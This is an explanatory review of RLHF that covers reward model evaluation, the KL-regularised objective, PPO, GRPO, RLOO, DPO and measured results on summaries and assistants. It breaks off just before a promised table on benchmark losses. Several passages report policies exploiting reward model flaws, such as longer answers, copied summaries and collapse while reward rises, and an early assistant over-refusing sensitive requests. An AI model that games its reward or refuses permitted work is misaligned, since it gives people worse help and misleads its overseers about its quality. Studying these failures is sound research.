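The simplest test of a reward model counts how often it gives the chosen output the higher score, using comparisons kept out of training. Disagreement between raters limits how high this accuracy can go. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Athene-RM-70B, a strong reward model at the time, agreed with 66.6% of the votes. That is comparable to the agreement between human raters, which is often only 63% to 77%.

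Benchmarks avoid some of this problem by using outputs that are clearly right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good output above three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A tie is a question with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring one correct colour over another.

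Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at picking answers that stayed on topic but only 66.3% at picking ones that followed precise instructions. Program checks, AI judges and the researchers' own verification determined most of the correct answers, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can spot errors better than it tests whether the model's scores match people's preferences.

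Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to see what helps. The choice of starting model mattered a great deal. In mathematics, reward models built on the small Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Most developers train on the comparisons only once for fear of overfitting, but eight of the eighteen best reward models were trained on them twice.

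### Whether accuracy predicts a better language model

A benchmark is useful for RLHF if reward models that score well on it train better language models. Several groups have checked this by using many reward models in the same way and measuring the language models that result. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. They treated each one in turn as the true human preferences and the others as imperfect copies. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting language models.

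The table gives the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the outputs it led to, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that early RLHF systems used, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model directly on comparisons.

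| Experiment | Reward models | How they were used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n, with n = 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |

Accuracy is informative, and more so for best-of-n than for PPO. But with only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.77 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also the best result among the many measures that Frick and colleagues tried. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest, produced language models that scored slightly below the starting model.

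Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Among reward models with the same origins as the language model, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to around 60, so a better benchmark score made little difference beyond a basic level. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different branch of the same family, even if it scored near the top. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

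Benchmarks are even worse at predicting PPO results when people's tastes differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. The correlations for two older datasets adapted for the same purpose were 0.03 and 0.14.

### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

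A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the distances between scores matter too. Suppose a language model usually writes one of three answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. The order may be perfect, but reinforcement learning favours outputs in proportion to how far they score above average, so it will hardly change the language model. Best-of-n always picks the top answer however small the margin, which helps explain why accuracy predicts its results better than those of reinforcement learning.

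Razin and colleagues measure the spread as the variance of the scores across the language model's own outputs. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained the language model with several reward models, including a copy of the stand-in modified to pull the scores closer together while still ranking every pair correctly. The language model improved much more slowly with this copy than with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. After one pass through the training prompts, variance correlated with true improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on the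 language model's own outputs correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial, perfectly accurate copy, and they don't claim that accuracy usually hurts. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model can also start to lower the true reward.

A benchmark can also test the wrong outputs. During training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, while benchmark outputs mostly come from other models. One reward model in the same experiments was right on 76% of pairs from a standard dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was going to train. However, Wen and colleagues found that testing on the policy's own outputs improved predictions only slightly for PPO and made them worse for best-of-n.

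Average accuracy can also hide a weakness that the policy will exploit during training. Frick and colleagues got their best predictions, with a correlation of 0.80, by giving more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's outputs longer and longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before judging. They had similar benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward was still rising.

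### Keeping up with a changing policy

Collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes is slow and expensive. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SAVE that updates the reward model without them. SAVE adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a given prompt. At each step, the policy writes several answers, and SAVE sorts them into those above and below the predicted average. It drops answers too close to the average to be informative, then trains the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart. The updated reward model rescores the answers, and the policy trains on the new scores.

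The initial reward model had 3 billion parameters and averaged 76.0% on six benchmarks. SAVE raised this average to 77.3% with one policy and 76.7% with another. Further training on old comparisons raised it to 76.4%, so much of the smaller gain may come from extra training of any kind. When the first policy stayed fixed, the average reached only 76.5%, which supports the idea that fresh outputs help. A simpler method that treated each group's highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a new comparison barely raised the average.

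Before this training, the policy won 31.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Training it with the original reward model lowered that to 30.2%, and training it with the improved reward model instead raised it to 33.9%. An AI judge decided all of these comparisons, and the policies had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

SAVE also gets its labels from the reward model it is meant to improve. If that model scores confident-sounding answers too highly, they will tend to land in the upper group, and training will raise their scores further. Fresh outputs can show where the reward model is uncertain, but correcting an error it makes with high certainty requires information from another source, such as a new human comparison.

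## How the language model is trained on preferences

Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model to score well on it without moving too far from the reference model.

### The objective

For a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average score of the outputs that the policy $\pi$ writes for this prompt. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by beta:

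$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Beta sets how heavily divergence is penalized. At beta 1, one unit of KL divergence cancels one unit of reward. Developers average $J$ over a large set of prompts.

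The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that it also preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

A value of beta means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving beta.

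### The best possible policy

If the policy could give any probability to any output, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each output's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take the log of the formula and solve for the reward:

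$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

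Suppose a model has only three possible replies to a prompt, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At beta 1, multiplying these by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.79, gives the new probabilities. At beta 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

| Reply | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, beta 1 | Best policy, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
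| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

As the policy moves away from the reference model, further gains in reward require more KL divergence. The first 0.65 of extra reward adds 0.32 of KL divergence, and the next 0.41 adds another 0.59. A policy that always wrote C would have an average reward of 2 but a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.61. At beta 1 its objective would be 0.39, below the reference model's 0.70.

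The same formula appears in older theories of human choice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) relates it to models of a person who seeks reward but incurs a penalty for departing from a default, for example because processing information takes effort.

Developers can't apply the formula directly to a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible output. LLaMA models choose from 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024), so there are more than $10^{450}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens. A real model also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so adjusting its answer to one affects its answers to others. Training therefore only approximates the best policy.

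### PPO, step by step

Proximal policy optimisation approaches the best policy by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. When it is applied to text, each token is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far.

Each round begins with a frozen copy of the current policy, which writes outputs for a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished output. The standard approach then subtracts the KL penalty from the score:

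$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose an explanation of opportunity cost scores 1.2, and the policy is three times as likely to write it as the reference model is. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11, which leaves a reward of about 1.1.

A result of 1.1 is good if it is higher than what the policy usually gets for this prompt. PPO trains another network, called the value model or critic, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

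For example, the value model might predict a reward of 0.7 after the prompt, 0.6 after a textbook definition, and 1.0 after a sentence about a student who gives up an hour's wages. One way to assign credit is to use the change in the prediction, which gives the definition −0.1 and the student sentence +0.4. Another is to subtract the earlier prediction from the final reward. If that reward is 1.1, the definition gets 0.4 and the student sentence gets 0.5. The first method relies heavily on the value model being accurate. The second relies on it less but is noisier, because each sentence's credit also depends on everything written after it. PPO usually blends the two, and a setting called lambda controls the mix.

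The policy then trains on the batch. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, if a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective further. If its advantage is negative, there is no further gain from lowering its probability below 0.08. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so clipping has no effect when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if the probability of the token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped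 term applies and training can push the probability back up.

Clipping lets PPO make several passes over the same outputs before it collects new ones. At the same time, the value model trains to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The updated policy then becomes the next frozen copy, and a new round begins.

Clipping discourages large changes to the policy within one round, but many small changes could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty discourages this because it is based on the policy's total distance from the reference model.

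Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit on updates. The average was negative because training on one task made the robot much worse than random. This is strong evidence that PPO needed the limit on these tasks, but the result may not carry over to language models, because the robot policies started out random and a fine-tuned language model does not.

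### Methods without a value model

PPO usually uses four large models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and it needs training too.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is much simpler than PPO, with no value model and no clipping. It treats the whole output as one action and raises or lowers its log probability in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. *REINFORCE leave-one-out*, or RLOO, samples several outputs for each prompt, and the baseline for each output is the average reward of the others.

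*Back to Basics* (2024) compared these methods with PPO on several datasets and language models. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO in every comparison. The paper argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for a model that has already been pretrained. That makes sense, since such a model starts with sensible outputs and is less likely to need protection from early mistakes.

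Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, also compares outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four explanations score 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so their advantages are −1.60, 0, 0.53 and 1.07. RLOO would give advantages of −0.8, 0, 0.27 and 0.53. The proportions are the same, so for a single prompt the two methods differ only in the size of the update.

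Dividing by the standard deviation matters more across prompts. Scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 would barely change the policy under RLOO, but GRPO turns them into advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. This helps if the reward model ranks the outputs correctly despite the tiny differences, but it amplifies noise if the differences are random. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the quality of these estimates depends on the group size, how varied the rewards are and which formula for standard deviation the developers use. If every output gets the same reward, the prompt only trains the policy to stay near the reference model.

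GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so it can't credit the student sentence more than the definition, as the value model is meant to do. It also needs more outputs per prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64. It also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, with a weight (beta) of 0.04.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but DeepSeekMath apparently updated its policy only once after each round of sampling. If so, the policy is still identical to the frozen copy when the update is calculated, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

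The original version also divides each output's contribution by its length. A bad output of 400 tokens is then penalised a quarter as much per token as a bad output of 100 tokens, so training can favour long bad outputs. Good outputs are reinforced more per token when they are short. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped this division because of the bias and because they found it made training less stable.

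### Best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the language model as it is and shows the user the highest-scoring of n outputs.

In the example with three replies, best-of-n picks C if it appears at least once in the n draws. With n = 4, the chance of that is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. The chances for B and A are 35% and 6%. Increasing n has a similar effect to lowering beta, and best-of-n needs seven or eight draws to produce C about as often as the best policy does at beta 0.5. Best-of-n also limits drift, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model.

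Best-of-n sampling takes n times as much computation to generate every answer, for as long as the model is in use. Rafailov and colleagues call this impractical even for moderate n. In their dialogue experiment, performance kept improving until n reached about 128. Developers can instead do the extra computation during training by fine-tuning the model on the winning outputs, which is called rejection sampling.

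### DPO

Direct preference optimisation uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the formula for the best policy. Solving that formula for the reward, as above, gives each output's reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, plus a term containing $Z$.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The $Z$ term is the same for both outputs because they answer the same prompt, so it cancels. If $y_c$ is the output a rater chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected, the loss becomes

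$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This works for the three replies. At beta 1, the best policy raises C's probability from 0.20 to 0.53 and cuts A's from 0.50 to 0.18. The log of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. The difference is 2, which equals C's reward minus A's, and calculating it doesn't require $Z$.

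At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the policy implicitly gives each output in a comparison a 50% chance of being preferred. Training raises the chosen output's probability relative to the rejected one's. As with a reward model, comparisons that the current policy gets wrong have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting and found that it could make the policy degenerate.

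The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen output becomes less likely. If the chosen output's probability halves and the rejected output's drops to an eighth of its earlier value, the loss still falls. The lost probability goes to other outputs, possibly ones nobody has compared. Some developers add a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen output to prevent this. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from that term in their mathematics experiments with fresh outputs, where the chosen outputs' probabilities didn't fall much anyway.

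DPO outperformed PPO in its first tests. In one, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure each method's performance on the actual objective. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time. These tests don't show which method is best for text, let alone for programming tasks, because the largest models had 6 billion parameters and later results from *Back to Basics* favour RLOO over DPO.

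### What stored pairs leave out

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the policy and the reference model, and it doesn't generate any text during training. Because the preference pairs are fixed, developers can calculate the reference probabilities once and save them. A small research group may be able to afford preference training only because of these savings.

DPO trains only on the outputs in its dataset. A reward model can score what the policy currently writes, although those scores might be wrong. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that stored comparisons can miss failures that only appear in the model's own outputs. For example, if training has given the policy a habit of ending every answer with an irrelevant question, old pairs without such questions can't correct it.

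The preference pairs may also come from a different model, whose outputs the policy would rarely generate. Rafailov and colleagues reduced this mismatch by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen outputs, then using the result as the reference model.

*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper about models that answer questions about images, argues that DPO learns little from chosen outputs that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the reference model gives a short reply a probability of one in a trillion, and DPO raises it to one in a million. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is a million. At beta 0.5, with the rejected output's probability unchanged, the policy's implied probability for the rater's choice is then 99.9%, so the pair has almost no further influence, even though the model will still hardly ever write the reply. PPO wouldn't do better, since it can only reinforce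 outputs it samples. Supervised fine-tuning is more suitable for teaching an answer that is completely new to the model.

A separate reward model can also have a statistical advantage over DPO when comparisons are scarce or the assumed model of preferences is wrong, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues. They consider DPO most attractive when the language model is flexible enough to represent people's preferences directly.

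### Fresh outputs and old ones

In on-policy, or online, training, the model learns from outputs generated by its current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set of old outputs. PPO and GRPO are online methods. DPO was designed to be offline, but its loss works on any preference pair, so developers can generate new pairs as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this approach mathematically and notes that purely offline data can reinforce undesirable behaviour in the model that produced it.

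The three replies help explain why fresh pairs are useful. If A, B and C are kinds of reply, each with many versions, the policy needs comparisons between two Cs to learn which version of C is best. Only 4% of the reference model's pairs compare two Cs (0.2 × 0.2), while 64% of the policy's pairs do after training at beta 0.5. The reference model's pairs mostly compare kinds of reply that the trained policy has nearly stopped writing.

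DeepSeekMath found this pattern in a small experiment with rejection sampling, where the model trained on its own correct answers to mathematics problems. At first, training on answers from the current model and from the starting model worked about equally well, because the two models were still similar. Later in training, the current model's answers worked clearly better.

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a larger comparison on ordinary chat requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several outputs per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs became a pair for DPO. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the outputs in advance. In the other versions, a copy of the policy wrote new outputs, and the researchers updated that copy every ten training steps, every five, or every step.

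AI judges then evaluated the trained models on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat a baseline model's, corrected for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (judge: GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard score (judge: GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, fresh outputs from a copy updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
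| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Every method that used fresh outputs beat offline DPO on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Among these methods, GRPO came last on AlpacaEval and first on Arena-Hard, so the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses seems to matter less than whether the outputs are fresh.

The outputs also don't need to come from the latest version of the model. Updating the copy that generates outputs only every few steps lowers AlpacaEval scores slightly, but it lets developers generate many outputs in parallel, which saves time when generation is slow. Updating the copy only every 100 steps made training on chat requests too unstable.

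The comparison is somewhat unfair to offline training. Training lasted 1,500 steps and a full pass through the prompts took only 32, so the offline run could repeat its pairs more than 40 times while the others kept receiving new ones. A larger stored dataset might have narrowed the gap. The fresh outputs also needed far more labels, which was practical only because a reward model supplied them. Online DPO therefore loses two of DPO's main advantages, since it needs a reward model and has to generate text during training.

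Some of the improvement may also come from exploiting biases in the reward model. Answers got longer during online training, which the researchers attribute to Athene-RM-8B's tendency to score longer answers higher. They used length-adjusted scores to choose which version of each model to test, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

In their mathematics experiment, a program checked the answers instead of a reward model, so the language model couldn't raise its score by exploiting a reward model's errors. Accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.1% with GRPO, and 58.7% with fully online DPO. Training on fresh outputs still helped, though less than in the chat results.

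*CroCo* (2026), which studied preference training across languages, found the opposite on Danish tests. Offline DPO improved the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in online training, where a separate reward model scores each new batch and the policy can keep moving towards outputs that model scores too highly. Offline DPO uses stored pairs, so the reward model's mistakes don't change during training.

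The gain of 0.6 points is small, and the tests included questions with fixed answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Still, the policy doesn't score higher on these tests just for matching a reward model's preferences, as it might with AI judges of chat answers. Training on fresh outputs gives the policy more relevant feedback but also more chances to learn the reward model's errors, so its value depends on how reliable the reward is.

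## Measured gains and losses in text

Researchers usually measure the effect of preference training by asking people to compare the trained model's outputs with a baseline's. The results depend heavily on the baseline. A pretrained model often fails to attempt the task, so it is much easier to beat than a model fine-tuned with supervision.

### Early results on summaries

Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In one task it continued excerpts from books, and raters picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. After the model had trained on 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred its continuations 88% of the time over the original model's and 77% of the time over those of a model whose reward came from an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

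The summarisation results were worse, although they looked even better. After training on 60,000 judgements, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. A baseline that copied the first three sentences beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

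Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model and found that the preference-trained model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The supervised model, which paraphrased more, did so in 8 and 19. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. That explains why raters preferred copied text to bad paraphrases, but not why they preferred it to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters looked mainly for copied text because they could check it quickly. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

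OpenAI supervised its raters much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, now measured on choices between two summaries. These raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. On Reddit posts, however, copying did poorly. The 2019 raters had preferred copying to the human summaries 97% of the time, which now looks like a mistake, although the 2020 project had also filtered out some of the worse Reddit summaries, which may explain part of the difference.

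The 2020 models' gains went beyond copying. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback got a 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

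The trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. Correcting for length lowered their win rate against the human summaries by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model. The improvement also carried over to news articles. Without any training on them, the larger model scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long.

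The comparison with supervised fine-tuning favours the feedback models. The supervised models imitated summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback models learned from thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised judgement. A fairer test would have spent the same hours on writing good example summaries, which the researchers said they could not afford. Their result is strong evidence that training on comparisons beats imitating ordinary web text, but it doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of a rater's time than writing them.

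### General assistants

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The best estimate of what the preference stage itself added is InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone.

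In the most famous result, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly held less knowledge, but it followed instructions. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while the large InstructGPT model wrote a story. Raters who had not produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The preference also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

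InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. TruthfulQA tests models on common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3's answers were both true and informative 25% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raised this only to 27%. PPO raised it to 75%, though the final version scored 69%. An automatic classifier produced these scores, but the researchers described the improvement in their human evaluations as small but significant.

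Some of the truthfulness came from giving less information. When the PPO model was prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 88% of its answers were true, but only 38% were both true and informative. InstructGPT could also hedge absurdly. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected this happened because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

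*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a more serious conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data produced an assistant that was helpful and much harder to provoke into bad behaviour than one trained for helpfulness alone. But early versions overreacted to anything sensitive and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

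Anthropic traced this to how it had collected the data. Refusing is much easier to learn than helping well, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request. Raters had also picked the more harmful reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few good responses to dangerous requests, such as explaining the danger and trying to change the person's mind. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem. Larger reward models also handled both goals better and were less sensitive to the mix of data.

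Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week, using comparisons of the latest models' replies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, but it had also trained on about 20% more data with better settings. To separate these effects, Anthropic trained two 52-billion-parameter models for helpfulness with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from early models, while the other used equal parts from early models, best-of-n outputs and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so fresh data helped even though the dataset was no larger.

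Anthropic's final reward model matched raters' choices 74% of the time on the early data but only 67% on the newest data, probably because the two replies being compared were by then both fairly good. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to professional writers playing the same role about 57% of the time, though Anthropic warned against assuming this would hold for real tasks.

### Which tasks gain most

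An average win rate can hide large differences between tasks. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) reported results by task in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, a study of ChatGLM, a mainly Chinese-language assistant from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained a reward model on 221,866 comparisons, then used PPO on models already trained with supervised fine-tuning. Human evaluators compared the 32-billion-parameter model's responses before and after PPO on 400 instructions, 50 for each of eight task types, and could declare a tie.

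Overall, the PPO model won 30% of comparisons and lost 15%. Its margin was largest in creative writing (40% wins, 8% losses) and smallest in mathematics (16% wins, 14% losses). GPT-4 also scored answers to a separate set of 683 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives the margin in the human evaluation and the change in GPT-4's score for five kinds of task that appear in both evaluations.

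| Task | Wins minus losses, human evaluation (32B) | Change in GPT-4's score (32B) | Change in GPT-4's score (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | +32 points | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| Role-play | +26 points | +0.58 | −0.18 |
| Knowledge | +22 points | −0.20 | +1.13 |
| Logic | +4 points | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Mathematics | +2 points | −0.02 | +0.86 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that human preferences tend to favour style and formatting over careful reasoning, so the reward model is better suited to creative tasks. This is plausible, because a rater can quickly see that one story is livelier than another but has to work through a proof to find the faulty step. If the reward model doesn't score right answers above wrong ones, training on its scores won't make right answers more common. Their reward model matched careful human judgements on only 65% of pairs.

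The evidence for the pattern is weaker than the human evaluation alone suggests. With 50 instructions per task, each margin could be off by roughly 15 points in either direction. GPT-4's scores for the larger model rose more for logic than for writing. For the smaller model, mathematics improved about twice as much as writing, perhaps because the model had more basic mistakes left to fix. The larger model's answers also grew from an average of 306 tokens to 380, which may account for some of the gain in writing.

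The margin on programming questions was 16 points in the human evaluation, which surprised the researchers because their reward model had trouble detecting errors in code. But these questions were mostly requests for practical guidance, such as how to install software on Linux.

### Losses on benchmarks

Preference training can also make a model worse at tasks that raters weren't asked to compare. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on standard language benchmarks and found that PPO lowered its scores on several of them. Developers often call this loss an alignment tax. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better in every row, but the rows use different scales.

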